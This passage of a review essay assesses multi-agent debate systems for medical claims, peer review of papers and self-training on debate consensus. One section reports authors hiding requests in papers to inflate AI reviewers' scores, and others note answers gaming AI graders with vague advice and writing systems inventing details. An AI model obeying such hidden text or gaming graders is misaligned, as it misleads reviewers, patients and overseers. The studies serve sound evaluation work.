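Chen, Tsai and Peng (2025), in *Exploring Health Misinformation Detection with Multi-Agent Debate*, came closer to isolating the effect of debate by holding the sources fixed. Their system retrieves ten articles about a health claim and decides whether each supports or refutes it. Each relevant article gets a weight from 0 to 6, depending on how many features of a scientific paper it has, such as findings and limitations. If articles with weights of 6 and 5 support the claim and one with a weight of 2 refutes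 it, the agreement score is (6 + 5 − 2) / 13 = 0.69. If the score is at least 0.7 in either direction, the system decides without a debate. Otherwise, as in this example, one agent argues from the supporting articles and another from the refuting ones until a judge decides.

The researchers measured performance with F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 100. Adding the debate raised F1 from 78.3 to 81.4 on one set of claims and from 74.3 to 82.4 on another, but lowered it from 85.5 to 83.1 on a third. These results are better evidence for debate than either experiment on clinical notes, because the articles were the same with and without the debate. But the version without debate only took a weighted vote among the articles. One agent reading the conflicting passages from both sides might have done as well, and Chen and colleagues did not test that.

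The planted errors also make the clinical task easier to score than real records would be. Given worked examples, BLUEmed caught about 199 of the 311 errors and wrongly flagged about 72 of the 286 correct notes. If only 5% of a hospital's notes contained such an error, BLUEmed would flag about 270 of every 1,000 notes at the same rates, and only about 32 of those flags would be right. Before relying on the system, a hospital would need clinicians to label a sample of its own notes, including ones the system had not flagged.

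### Answers revised until two AI graders approve

A grader can also send a text back for revision. In *Improving the Safety and Trustworthiness of Medical AI via Multi-Agent Evaluation Loops* (2026), Ghafoor, Islam and colleagues had one model answer a medical request and two others grade the answer. Meta's Llama 3.1 scored it from 0 to 9 for violations of the American Medical Association's ethical principles, and Microsoft's Phi-4 rated its risk from 1 to 5. An answer passed if both scores were 2 or lower. Otherwise, the first model revised it using the graders' combined feedback, with a limit of five versions. This is critique and revision rather than debate, because the graders didn't answer each other's arguments.

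The test used 900 requests designed to provoke unsafe answers. DeepSeek-R1 passed on 94.2% of them and needed an average of 2.34 versions, counting the original answer. Med-PaLM, a medical model from Google, passed on 91.8% and needed 2.67. On emergency requests, DeepSeek-R1's average ethics score fell from 4.8 to 0.6.

The reported counts are inconsistent. For each model, the numbers of answers that passed after one to five versions add up to all 900, yet 52 of DeepSeek-R1's answers and 74 of Med-PaLM's reportedly never passed. These counts also give lower averages than those reported, at 2.1 versions per answer for DeepSeek-R1 and 2.3 for Med-PaLM.

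A more serious problem is that no clinician checked the scores. The two models that asked for the revisions also graded the results, so an answer could score higher by suiting their preferences. The risk scale makes this easier because its lowest level is for answers with no actionable medical guidance. In the warfarin case, advice to arrange a blood test within a few days could count as moderate risk and fail. A vague suggestion to talk to a doctor would pass more easily, but the patient might never learn that the two drugs interact.

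Ghafoor and colleagues acknowledge that the graders' judgements need validation against clinicians' labels. Clinicians would have to rate the usefulness and safety of answers from before and after revision, without knowing which was which.

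## Debating agents as reviewers of academic papers

The clinical notes in the last section contained at most one planted error each, so a program could mark every verdict as right or wrong. A research paper can have a dozen faults, and experts will disagree about which matter. A useful review finds real faults and describes them precisely enough for the authors to fix them. It also distinguishes a flaw that undermines the conclusions from a badly labelled figure. Authors can act on "The abstract promises broad use, but every experiment involves a solo instrument" more easily than on "The experiments are too narrow", which could appear in a review of almost any paper.

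### Why human reviews are an imperfect standard

Developers often score an AI reviewer by how closely its comments match those of human reviewers. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) object that this rewards imitation, when human reviewers mostly need help with the slow work of checking a paper for errors.

Human reviewers are also inconsistent. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2014 experiment at NeurIPS, a major AI conference, in which two independent committees disagreed on about a quarter of the papers. Teo and colleagues compared human reviews of the same papers for similarity of meaning and found scores of only about 12 to 18 out of 100. An AI reviewer can therefore agree with people as much as they agree with each other and still miss a fatal error. Scoring it by that agreement would also penalize a correct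 objection that no human reviewer had raised.

Teo and colleagues planted contradictions in 257 conference papers to measure error detection directly. A model mapped each paper's claims, evidence and methods, and how they connect to the main claims. A model then rewrote one passage at a time to contradict the rest of the paper, producing 1,164 altered versions. The researchers rated contradictions in a main claim as the most serious, and those further from the main claims on the map as less serious.

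Teo and colleagues' own system, Multi-Layered Review, caught more than 70% of the contradictions in main claims, about four times as many as the next best system. It uses a single agent, with no debate. The agent goes through the paper three times, first to outline it, then to write detailed notes and criticisms, and finally to write the review. Part of the system's lead came from running on a Claude model, while its rivals used OpenAI models. The simplest rival improved considerably when Teo and colleagues switched it to the same Claude model.

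Real errors were much harder to find. On papers that authors had withdrawn because of a known mistake, mostly in mathematics and physics, Multi-Layered Review identified the exact mistake in 16.1% of cases. AgentReview, whose reviews were closest in meaning to human ones, did so in 5.7%.

### Dividing the work and simulating a conference

D'Arcy and colleagues introduced MARG, one of the first multi-agent reviewers, in 2024. Each worker agent held a different part of the paper, and a leader agent coordinated them. Specialist agents asked separate questions about experiments, clarity and impact. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?*, a survey of the field by Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), describes a last stage in which another group of agents checks each comment and decides together whether to revise or drop it.

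According to Thakkar and colleagues, MARG reduced the share of generic comments, a common complaint about AI reviews, from 60% with GPT-4 to 29%. But MARG changed how the agents read the paper, which questions they asked and how they filtered the comments, so we can't tell from these figures how much the final discussion contributed.

In AgentReview, also from 2024, Jin and colleagues instead simulate reviewers, authors and area chairs to study peer review itself. Area chairs are the senior researchers who weigh the reviews and recommend a decision. An experimenter can make one simulated reviewer knowledgeable and another ignorant, then observe how the outcome changes. According to Wu and colleagues, AgentReview was used to study influences including authority bias, the tendency to give too much weight to a person's status.

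Such a simulation can suggest what to look for at a real conference, but it can't establish how human reviewers behave. If simulated reviewers drift towards a shared opinion, that may be because language models tend to conform, rather than because of anything in peer review itself.

### A round table of six reviewers

RoundtableReview is a clearer case of debate, because agents challenge one another's comments and can have them removed. In *Discuss More, Comment Less*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave six roles to copies of one model, GLM-5.2. Three roles are academics and three are from industry, and each looks up a different kind of outside source. For example, the senior academic searches for survey articles and the technical expert for software projects.

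A program first sorts the paper's text by purpose, such as motivation, method, evidence or risks, and records where each passage comes from. Each agent then writes up to three comments without seeing the others'. Each comment must state the problem, its cause and a suggested revision. If the authors have already acknowledged a limitation, agents may not present it as a new weakness unless it severely undermines the conclusions and the authors offer no remedy.

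One of the reviewed papers tests how well an AI system learns to answer questions about medical images when some of its training labels are wrong. The paper creates wrong labels by replacing correct answers with similar incorrect ones, using the language model BERT to measure similarity. RoundtableReview's final comment was that nobody could reproduce this step, because the paper did not specify the version of BERT, the similarity measure or any threshold. The published example gives only this comment and the resulting revision, so the discussion in the next two paragraphs is invented, but it follows the system's rules.

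Suppose the technical expert raises the problem and also asks for tests on three more datasets. Each of the other five agents labels the comment "agree", "needs improvement" or "disagree", and has to explain any objection. Two agree. The industry manager replies that the missing details are a real problem but that extra datasets wouldn't make the method easier to reproduce. The system drops a comment at once if three of the five disagree. Fewer than three do here, so the technical expert answers the criticism and decides whether to keep, revise or withdraw the comment. The expert removes the request for more datasets and keeps the rest.

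The agents, except the one that wrote the comment, then vote on the revised version. The senior academic's vote counts 1.8, the junior academic's 1.2, the cross-disciplinary researcher's 1.32, the strategic leader's 1.35 and the industry manager's 0.9. The comment is kept if its score, the weighted votes for it minus those against, is above zero. If the two academics and the manager vote for it and the other two vote against, the score is 3.9 − 2.67 = 1.23. If only the two academics support it, the score is 3.0 − 3.57 = −0.57, and the authors never see the comment. Finally, a chair agent merges overlapping comments into a report with three to six recommendations.

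Some of these rules could remove good comments. Each agent must disagree with at least three comments and may fully agree with no more than five. If it disagrees with too few, the program changes some of its "needs improvement" labels to disagreements. As in the examination experiments, forcing agents to disagree can produce objections they would not otherwise have made. The weights are also odd, because the strategic leader, whose outside source is a collection of Chinese policy documents, has more influence than the technical expert, whose vote has a weight of only 0.99.

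### What discussion added to the round table

Zhou and colleagues tested the system on 80 papers written by AI. Two writing systems, ARIS and PaperOrchestra, each wrote 40 papers using research ideas and experiment logs from 40 conference papers, then revised each paper after receiving a review of it. Three AI judges compared the versions and preferred the revised paper to the original in 87.5% to 97.5% of cases, depending on the judge and the writing system.

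A review from a single GLM-5.2 model, without roles or discussion, was about as useful as one from RoundtableReview. When the judges compared papers revised after each kind of review, RoundtableReview won more often in two of the six combinations of judge and writing system, lost more often in three and tied in one. However, it made only about four comments per paper, compared with 15 to 18 from the single model, which is an advantage for a busy author.

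The shorter reviews are more likely due to the limits on how much each agent and the chair could write than to discussion. When Zhou and colleagues removed discussion and kept the independent reviews, the average was still only 4.4 or 4.5 comments, compared with 4.2 or 4.3 in the full system.

Removing the discussion also had little effect on quality. The share of revised papers that judges preferred to the originals fell by between zero and 7.5 percentage points, or at most three of a writing system's 40 papers. Removing the voting weights lowered the share from about 88% to 53% with PaperOrchestra but hardly changed it with ARIS. Zhou and colleagues tuned the weights, which may have favoured the full system if they used the same papers. With results this uneven, a difference of three papers is weak evidence that discussion helps.

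Three human raters also compared revised versions of six papers from each writing system. For the ARIS papers, they preferred RoundtableReview's version to the single model's in 14 of 18 comparisons. However, the raters' agreement was only 0.087 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so a different group might well have reached another result.

Using revised papers as the measure has a further problem. After the comment about BERT, the writing system added a specific version, a similarity measure and a formula. In response to a vaguer comment from a rival reviewer, it added a similarity threshold and random sampling, which changed the method the paper described. Both revisions look more precise than the original, so a judge who only compares the two papers may reward a detail that the writing system made up.

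### Looking for limitations the authors left out

*Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) describes a system for a narrower task, finding limitations that a paper's authors did not acknowledge. Five "skeptics" work separately, one each on the scope of the claims, methodology, theory, reproducibility and fairness. Each raises a concern and supports it with a quotation from the paper. An advocate answers on behalf of the authors, and the skeptic then revises or withdraws the concern. A moderator rules on it and can ask for up to two follow-up concerns that are more specific. Finally, a single model call reviews each surviving concern from all five points of view.

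One published debate is about a paper on DDSP, a method for generating sound. The scope skeptic objected to the claim of "broad applicability" in the abstract, because the experiments used only singing and instruments playing one note at a time. The advocate agreed but replied that the authors had meant broader use as a direction for future work. The skeptic then dropped the general complaint and argued that the results were narrow even within audio, because the authors had tested no music with several notes or instruments at once. The moderator judged this a major concern and asked for follow-ups on the missing tests and the limits of the method's design.

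The revised concern is more useful to the authors than the first one. But the advocate offered little resistance, so the skeptic might have improved the comment just as much if asked to be more specific. In another debate about the same paper, the theory skeptic looked for faulty proofs, found none, and withdrew. This was sensible, since an agent with an assigned specialty could instead invent a problem to justify its role.

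The benchmark has 414 machine-learning papers with 1,905 limitations that reviewers or later papers had pointed out and the authors had not acknowledged. The main test used 100 of these papers. In the table, precision is the share of a system's concerns that matched a known limitation, and coverage is the share of known limitations that appeared among its first ten concerns. All versions used Claude Opus 4.6.

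| Version | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| One agent reasoning step by step, no debate | 22.5% | 32.6% |
| One general skeptic, with debate | 24.0% | 7.6% |
| Five skeptics with debate, no follow-ups or final review | 21.4% | 14.9% |
| Five skeptics with debate and follow-ups | 34.6% | 34.0% |
| Full system | 40.3% | 36.1% |

None of these versions removes only the debate. The closest comparison is between the first two rows, where adding debate to a single general critic raised precision by only 1.5 points. The critic's coverage was far lower mainly because it raised few concerns. Precision rose substantially only when the moderator could request follow-ups and then when the final review was added. The follow-ups grow out of the debates, so debate may have helped indirectly, but a single agent could also be asked to develop its best concerns.

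The agents only partly succeeded in tying their concerns to evidence. The skeptics' instructions forbid made-up quotations, but only 61.6% of the full system's quotations appeared word for word in the paper, compared with 78.2% for the single agent. *Tree-of-Concerns* attributes this to agents combining evidence from several sections. Even so, a quotation should be exact enough for an author to find by searching the paper. The systems also worked with only 12,000 characters of each paper, roughly 2,000 words, so an agent could report that something was missing when it appeared elsewhere in the paper.

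### The trial of AI feedback at ICLR 2025

Conferences have so far used simpler systems, in which several model calls run in sequence without debate. In late 2024, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) tested one that commented on the human reviews, not on the papers themselves. ICLR's *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality* says the aim was to improve the discussion between authors and reviewers, not to argue for or against a paper.

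In Thakkar and colleagues' system, two copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet independently looked for vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered and unprofessional remarks in peer reviews. A third call merged their suggestions, a fourth removed inaccurate or petty ones, and a fifth put the rest into a standard format. The fourth call acted as a critic, but no agent could reply to it. One reviewer asked how a method performed on the language model Llama. The feedback pointed to a table with results for Llama 2, and the reviewer changed the question to ask about Llama 3 on a particular dataset.

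The trial covered 44,831 reviews of 11,553 papers. Thakkar and colleagues randomly selected about half of the reviews for feedback, and 18,946 received it. Reviewers later updated 26.6% of these, compared with 9.4% of reviews in the control group. The 26.6% figure leaves out about 3,500 selected reviews that received no feedback, mostly because the system rated them good enough. Even if reviewers had updated none of those, the rate among all selected reviews would be 22.4%, so the feedback very probably caused many of the revisions.

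It is less certain whether the reviews improved. Two AI researchers compared original and revised versions without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version in 89 of 100 cases. But these cases came from reviews in which the reviewer had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions. Overall, reviewers adopted an estimated 17.7% of suggestions.

Feedback also led to slightly longer discussions. Authors' replies were 6% longer when a reviewer had been selected for feedback, and reviewers' responses to them were 5.5% longer. Papers with at least one selected review had an acceptance rate of 32.3%, compared with 30.8% for the rest, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial didn't test whether debate would have produced better suggestions. Randomly assigning reviewers to two versions of the system at the next conference could answer that question.

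### An AI review for every paper at AAAI-26

The AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence gave every paper that reached full review an AI-written report. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* how GPT-5 reviewed 22,977 papers in less than a day for under $1 each. Every report was clearly labeled and contained no score or recommendation. It appeared alongside at least two human reviews and replaced none of them.

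GPT-5 examined each paper's argument, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance in five stages. It could run code to check calculations and search the web for related work. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. No second agent defended the paper or challenged the criticisms, so this was self-review.

To test the procedure, Biswas and colleagues planted 783 errors in versions of 120 papers from the previous year's conference. The full system found 63.9% of them, compared with 42.9% for a single prompt to the same kind of model. But the system sometimes lost errors it had already found. Of the errors about significance, the stage devoted to that topic found 53.3%, but only 44.8% appeared in the final review. A debating reviewer should have to beat a staged system like this one, because it could beat a single prompt simply by dividing the work better.

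Authors and reviewers also filled in 5,834 questionnaires, of which about 2,000 concerned AI reviews. On a five-point scale, respondents rated AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human ones for finding technical errors and 0.48 points higher for thoroughness. They also rated AI reviews as more likely to exaggerate minor problems (by 0.38 points) and to contain technical errors (by 0.22 points). Overall, 53.9% found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not.

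These ratings are encouraging, but they don't show that the AI reviews were more accurate. Respondents chose whether to take part and knew which reviews came from AI. Authors were more favourable than reviewers, perhaps partly because an AI review could not recommend rejection. Thakkar and colleagues cite research in which length strongly influenced how people judged reviews, and many AAAI respondents found the AI reviews too long.

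The reviewers' answers suggest that AI works better as an addition to human review than as a replacement for it. Of the reviewers, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had raised concerns a person would have struggled to find, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. Only 13.8% reported that it had changed their view of the paper.

### Errors and shared blind spots

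Invented references, a well-known fault of earlier chatbots, were rare in the AAAI reviews. Biswas and colleagues checked 1,356 citations in 100 of the reviews and found one real error, an existing paper listed under the wrong venue. Misreadings of equations and tables were a bigger problem. The most common complaint in the written comments was poor judgement of a paper's novelty and importance, which is also the hardest part of a review to check automatically.

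Authors who tried Multi-Layered Review had a similar experience, agreeing with 92% of the strengths they rated but only 68% of the weaknesses. Some of that gap may come from authors defending their own work. Still, Teo and colleagues offer no evidence that the disputed weaknesses were real, and an author who acts on a false one could spend weeks on an unnecessary experiment.

An error matters more when the same system reviews every paper, because a single model may overlook the same kind of problem thousands of times, while human reviewers have different gaps in their knowledge. Teo and colleagues found that their system concentrated on whether results were valid, while human reviewers commented more on novelty and clear writing. At AAAI, ratings of thoroughness varied less for AI reviews than for human ones. That could mean the quality of AI reviews is more dependable, but the ratings don't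 show whether those reviews shared the same omissions.

Specialised roles can make the comments more varied. In tests of *Tree-of-Concerns*, 65% to 89% of the concerns raised by systems without its specialised skeptics were about scope and methodology. With five separate skeptics, that share fell to 51%, and the share about fairness rose from under 3% to 18.5%. The system's developers believe that human reviewers have neglected fairness, and they may be right. But an agent assigned to find fairness problems may also find too many, and the added variety is useful only if the additional concerns are sound.

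### Papers written to influence an AI reviewer

Authors can also try to manipulate an AI reviewer by hiding a request for a favourable report in their paper. Teo and colleagues tested this on 50 rejected papers and found that all the review systems were strongly affected. For the simplest system, the average score that a separate model inferred from its reviews rose from 6.9 to 9.3 out of 10. AgentReview's rose from 5.5 to 7.2, so using several agents did not prevent the manipulation, as the same hidden text can mislead every agent that reads it.

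Two design choices may help, though neither is sufficient. Multi-Layered Review detected the hidden text in only eight of the 50 papers, probably in part because its model received images of the pages as well as the text, and the added words were invisible in the images. Another system used a final agent that combined the reviews without receiving the hidden instruction, and its inferred score rose by only 0.7 points, although the system's own scores rose by 1.3 points.

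The organisers of AAAI-26 kept their exact prompts secret to make it harder for authors to write papers aimed at the system. Another model checked the reviews for offensive language, bias and missing sections, and people inspected the ones it flagged. That model was not given the papers, so it could not check whether a suspiciously favourable review was deserved. Leaving decisions to people was the stronger safeguard. Because the AI reviews contained no scores, a paper written to manipulate the system could gain only a flattering review, which the senior reviewers would read alongside at least two human ones.

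## Fine-tuning models on the answers their debates agree on

The debates described so far left the models unchanged, so each new question required another full set of model runs. Du and colleagues proposed training a model on the answers its debates settle on, which would avoid this. In the simplest version, which needs no human labels, several copies of a model debate a question, a program treats the majority's final answer as correct, and fine-tuning makes the model more likely to give such answers without a debate.

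An early example is DebateGPT, by Subramaniam and colleagues. *ACC-Debate* (2024), which proposes training teams of models to collaborate, describes DebateGPT as using debate to get better fine-tuning data. The debate produced good example answers that people or a stronger model would otherwise have to write.

In January 2025, Subramaniam and the whole of Du's 2023 team extended the idea to training a group of models. All start as copies of one model. Some become generators, which write the first answers, and others become critics, which read those answers and write improved ones. Each generator trains on its own first answers that match the debate's final majority answer. Each critic trains on its own contributions to debates where it ended up with the majority answer, whether it started out wrong or was right throughout.

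The models train on separate data because a single model that keeps learning from its own output tends to settle into a few lines of reasoning, after which further training adds little. Training on separate data makes the copies differ from one another and preserves a wider range of approaches. The group kept improving over many more rounds of fine-tuning than a single model trained on its own answers.

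### From a debate to a training pair

Both of these methods train models only to imitate good answers. In *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), mainly at Meta, also used the answers that were outvoted. They trained four small open models with two to eight billion parameters. Three copies of a model answered each of 1,500 training questions, read one another's responses and revised once, much as in Du's procedure. A program then sorted the three final responses into a majority and a minority. If all three answers differed, it picked one as the "majority" at random.

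In one published debate, three agents calculated the total price of an $80 jacket and a $50 pair of trousers after a 20% discount on both. One agent correctly answered $104. Another added the discount instead of subtracting it and answered $156. The third added the reduced price of the jacket to the discount on the trousers and answered $74. After reading the other responses, both mistaken agents corrected their answers.

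This successful debate produces no training pair, because there is no losing response to reject. If the third agent had stuck to $74, the program would have paired each of the two $104 responses with the $74 response. The prompt for each pair contains the question and what other agents wrote in the first round. The model learns to prefer the whole $104 response, including its reasoning, to the $74 response.

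Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model on these pairs. It serves the same purpose as RLHF but doesn't need a separate reward model. DPO gives each response a score of 0.1 × ln(p / p₀), where p is the model's current probability of writing that response and p₀ is its probability before training. The same formula as in RLHF then turns the two scores into a predicted probability that the $104 response is preferred to the $74 one. Both scores start at zero, so the prediction is initially 50%. If training doubles the probability of writing the $104 response and halves that of the $74 response, the scores become 0.069 and −0.069 and the prediction rises to 53.5%. Further training pushes the prediction towards 100%.

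Samanta and colleagues compared DPO with three other ways of using the same debates. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate the majority responses and ignores the rest. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) labels each response as good or bad without pairing them. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has the model write new responses and rewards those whose answers match the debate's majority. If five of eight new responses match, the average reward is 0.625, so GRPO makes the five above that average more likely and the three below it less likely.

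### Debate labels compared with correct answers

Samanta and colleagues repeated the training with correct-answer labels to measure how much accuracy is lost without them. The table shows the scores for one agent answering alone, averaged across all four models and two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and the harder MATH. The average before training was 37.3%.

| Training method | Labels from debates | Correct answers as labels | Debate labels ahead |
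|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 36.2% | 35.7% | 5 of 8 |
| GRPO | 42.8% | 44.5% | 2 of 8 |
| KTO | 48.9% | 40.2% | 4 of 8 |
| DPO | 51.4% | 49.1% | 6 of 8 |

Debate labels did better in 17 of these 32 comparisons. When the trained agents debated instead of working alone, they did better in 15 of 32, with one tie. These results support the paper's claim that the two kinds of label are comparable, but not that debate labels are better. The large gap for KTO comes almost entirely from Llama-3B, whose score on GSM8K fell from 57.3% to 27.3% after training on correct answers. Correct labels should not make a model that much worse, so the training run probably went wrong.

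Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to imitate majority responses barely helped, while training models to distinguish majority from minority responses helped a great deal. The weak SFT result doesn't refute the method with generators and critics, because the SFT version had no specialised roles and trained for only one cycle.

It is less clear what the models learned. Samanta and colleagues limited each response to 256 tokens to save computation, and the untrained models often reached that limit before giving an answer. An unfinished response is wrong under either kind of label, so training on either would teach a model to be brief. This may be part of the reason the two kinds of label led to similar results.

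Removing the limit raised untrained Qwen-2B's score on MATH from 11.6% to 38.9%. Training added much less, 15.2 points with the limit and 6.3 without it. On GSM8K, training added 26.8 points with the limit and still added 22.4 without it. Samanta and colleagues attribute at least 69% of the gains to better reasoning, and all of Qwen's gain on MATH. The 69% figure is plausible for most of the tests, but the claim about Qwen on MATH is hard to reconcile with the effect of removing the limit.

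Some of the gains on other subjects are also hard to interpret. After training on mathematics, Qwen's score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose 16.3 points, from under 1% to about 17%. Guessing among the four options would score 25%. On commonsense questions, its score rose from 3.8% to 63.4%, but the researchers estimate that 38 of those roughly 60 points came from putting answers in the required format.

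### What the debate adds to a vote

A developer could skip the debate and train on a majority vote among the agents' first answers. Samanta and colleagues compared the two approaches using DPO on the same four models and two sets of problems. Training on the debates did better in all eight cases, averaging 59.4% compared with 51.8%.

This is among the better results for debate in the literature, but the comparison was slightly uneven. A debate produced six responses per question, while the vote used only three, and training on debates took more computing time. A vote among six independent answers would have been a fairer baseline.

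The arguments that agents read seem to have mattered little to the training. When Samanta and colleagues left the other agents' responses out of the training prompts, a single agent's average accuracy hardly changed, and the accuracy of a debating team's vote fell by about one point. The advantage over voting therefore probably comes from better labels and revised responses, or from the additional computation.

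### When the majority is wrong

Another published debate shows how this kind of training can teach a mistake. Amber and Josh have a flight at 8 pm and should check in two hours early. The drive takes 45 minutes, and parking and walking to the terminal take another 15, so they have to leave home by 5 pm.

One agent worked out that they should be at the airport by 6 pm, then added the hour of travel and answered 7 pm. Another ignored the check-in time, added the hour to the departure time and answered 9 pm. The third answered 5 pm. After reading the other responses, the first agent gave up its half-right reasoning and switched to 9 pm. The third kept its answer and pointed out that the others were adding time when they should be working backwards. But all three wrote their final responses at the same time, so the others never saw this objection.

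The majority answer is now 9 pm, an hour after the plane leaves. The program pairs each of the two 9 pm responses with the correct 5 pm response, which it marks as rejected. Samanta and colleagues found that training mostly works by making rejected responses less likely, while the likelihood of preferred ones changes little. These pairs would therefore mainly teach the model to avoid the only sound reasoning in the debate. A vote on the first answers would have been a three-way tie, with a one-in-three chance of picking the correct answer.

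Such pairs were common. In a sample of 742 problems, 68.0% of majority responses were correct, but so were 28.1% of minority responses, which the models learned to avoid. Whenever a minority response is correct, the majority response must be wrong.

The models still improved, and some corrected errors of this kind. In a problem about how far a car can go on a full tank, two untrained agents answered 48 miles and outvoted the one that had correctly answered 300. After training, all three answered 300. Careless mistakes differ from one question to the next, so wrong pairs probably push the model toward many different mistakes, while correct pairs repeatedly reinforce the same sound methods.

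A misconception that all the copies share would not cancel out in this way. In the warfarin case, two of the three agents initially saw no problem with the antibiotic. If they had kept that view, training would have taught the model to stop warning about the interaction. The same gap in the model's knowledge would produce the same wrong majority for similar patients, and every such pair would reinforce the error.

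Repeating the cycle could make such an error harder to remove. After one cycle, the share of GSM8K debates in which Qwen's three agents ended in agreement rose from 13.4% to 43.4%. When all three agree on a wrong answer, DPO has no pair to train on, while SFT and GRPO reinforce the mistake. In the experiment, second and third cycles usually added another one to three points, so performance on mathematics showed no sign of collapse. Samanta and colleagues acknowledge that the method could amplify a model's existing biases.

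An agent that knows more can break a wrong consensus. In *Debate, Reflect, and Distill*, Zhou, Huang and Liao (2025) had a small student model, Mistral-7B, debate with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro for up to four rounds. After each round, a program checked every answer against the correct one. Agents with wrong answers had to reflect on their mistakes, and the others told them what to fix. The student trained first on the correct responses, then on pairs of correct and incorrect responses from the same stage of a debate.

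The student's average score on science and mathematics questions rose from 24.0% to 38.2%. Training it on responses from the best single teacher, without debate, raised the score to 35.2%, so most of the improvement came from copying a stronger model. The procedure also requires correct answers throughout, so it may make better use of labels a developer already has, but it can't replace them.

### Why agreement is a better guide to sums than to advice

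Agreement between agents can stand in for an answer key on mathematics problems because each problem has one right answer and many possible wrong ones. Suppose two agents answer independently, and each is right 30% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over seven wrong answers. They agree on the right answer 9% of the time and on a wrong one 7 × 0.1² = 7% of the time. An answer they agree on is therefore right 56% of the time, compared with 30% for a single agent's answer. If every error were the same wrong answer, they would agree on it 49% of the time, and an agreed answer would be right only 16% of the time.

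This helps explain how a model that solved fewer than 8% of the MATH problems could still learn from its own debates. It also indicates that the method should fail on questions with a popular wrong answer and on questions so hard that agents almost never find the right one. Qwen solved none of a set of competition problems within the 256-token limit, and Samanta and colleagues concluded that its agreement on them was useless for training.

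The method does not suit medical advice or reviews of papers. Two good replies to the patient on warfarin might not share a single sentence, so a program can't simply count them as the same answer. Copies of one model are also likely to leave out the same things, and might all omit the blood test, so their agreement on advice may indicate only what the model usually says.

Samanta and colleagues compared debate labels with an answer key, not with human preferences. Developers need human preferences least in mathematics, because a program can check the result. RLHF is most useful for questions such as how much risk to mention to a worried patient, or how bluntly to criticise a paper. Copies of a model may agree on an answer to these questions that patients or authors don't share.

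Projects that applied debate to open-ended text therefore used it in other ways. In *CoEvol*, agents debate how to improve an existing response to an instruction, and the system then turns the debate into advice, edits the response and judges the result. Models trained on the improved responses did better on two instruction-following benchmarks. *RLDF* used debates between models in several roles to collect more and less biased examples, which replaced human feedback in training a reward model. In both cases the data depend on a model's judgement of quality, which is a weaker basis than independent agreement on a number.

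### Summaries of health conversations

Summarisation is a useful test because good summaries can differ and labels are scarce. In *Compact Language Models with Iterative Text Refinement for Health Dialogue Summarization*, Cheng, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) wanted small models to summarise a user's earlier conversations with a health assistant. Privacy rules can prevent developers from sending such conversations to an outside model, and expert annotators are expensive.

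In Cheng and colleagues' method, two to four copies of a model each summarise the conversation. Each copy then criticises its own summary, looking for repetition and omissions, and revises it without seeing the others. A final model call merges the summaries. Cheng and colleagues kept the copies apart because summarising is subjective and they wanted to preserve different views of the same conversation. They also let each copy comment on any part of its summary, because a detail that seems irrelevant may matter later. For example, a trip to a concert becomes medically relevant if the person later asks where they might have caught Covid. For comparison, they also ran a conventional debate, but replaced the majority vote with the same kind of merging step.

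Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared each summary with one by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash twice, with the order swapped the second time. The table shows the share of 161 private conversations for which Claude chose Gemini's summary both times, so lower figures are better. The last column shows results for models that Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned to write a summary in a single call.

| Model | Rounds | Single summary | Separate revision | Debate | After fine-tuning |
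|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3 | 34.2% | 31.1% | 14.9% | 35.4% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 3 | 50.3% | 50.3% | 90.1% | 27.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1 | 57.1% | 57.1% | 77.6% | 25.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 | 77.6% | 88.2% | 83.9% | 46.0% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 1 | 81.4% | 80.8% | 82.0% | not tested |
| DeepSeek-Qwen-1.5B | 1 | 91.3% | 85.7% | 92.6% | not tested |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 3 | 98.8% | 98.8% | 100.0% | 91.9% |

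Debate did worse than separate revision for five of the seven models, and much worse for Phi-3-Mini. On one of the public sets of medical conversations, Phi-3-Mini's debated summaries also scored 42 points lower on average. Yet the best result in the table came from debate with Llama-3.2-3B, which was already the strongest model when it wrote a single summary. A model may need a certain level of skill before other agents' drafts help it more than they confuse it.

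The comparison has flaws that favour separate revision. Cheng and colleagues chose the number of copies and rounds that worked best for their own method, then used the same settings for debate. For three of the models, the best setting was a single round, which in their method involves no feedback. The 20-point gap for Gemma-2-2B therefore can't show that self-criticism works better than debate, and may come from differences in the prompts or in how the model merged the drafts.

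Cheng and colleagues had Llama-3.2-3B summarise 375 other conversations by separate revision, then trained five models, including Llama-3.2-3B itself, to reproduce the summaries. Four models improved, three of them by more than 20 points, but Llama-3.2-3B, the only one that learned from its own summaries, did slightly worse than before. Its decline is the opposite of what happened with mathematics problems, but the evidence is weak because it comes from one model and one training run. The other models were mostly learning from a better summariser, much as Mistral learned from its teachers. Cheng and colleagues did not fine-tune any model on summaries from debates.

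Four medical experts also compared 30 of Phi-3-Mini's separately revised summaries with Gemini's. All four preferred Phi-3-Mini's more often, by margins ranging from 7 to 40 percentage points. Two picked a winner in every pair, while another judged 14 of the 30 pairs about equally good. None saw a debated summary, so the low scores for debate come from an AI judge's preferences.

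## The 2018 proposal to train AI by debate before a human judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two agents debate and rewarding the one that a human judge declares the winner. The aim was to keep a human judge even if AI systems came to know more than the people who train them. Fine-tuning on the answers that debates settle on leaves out that judge.

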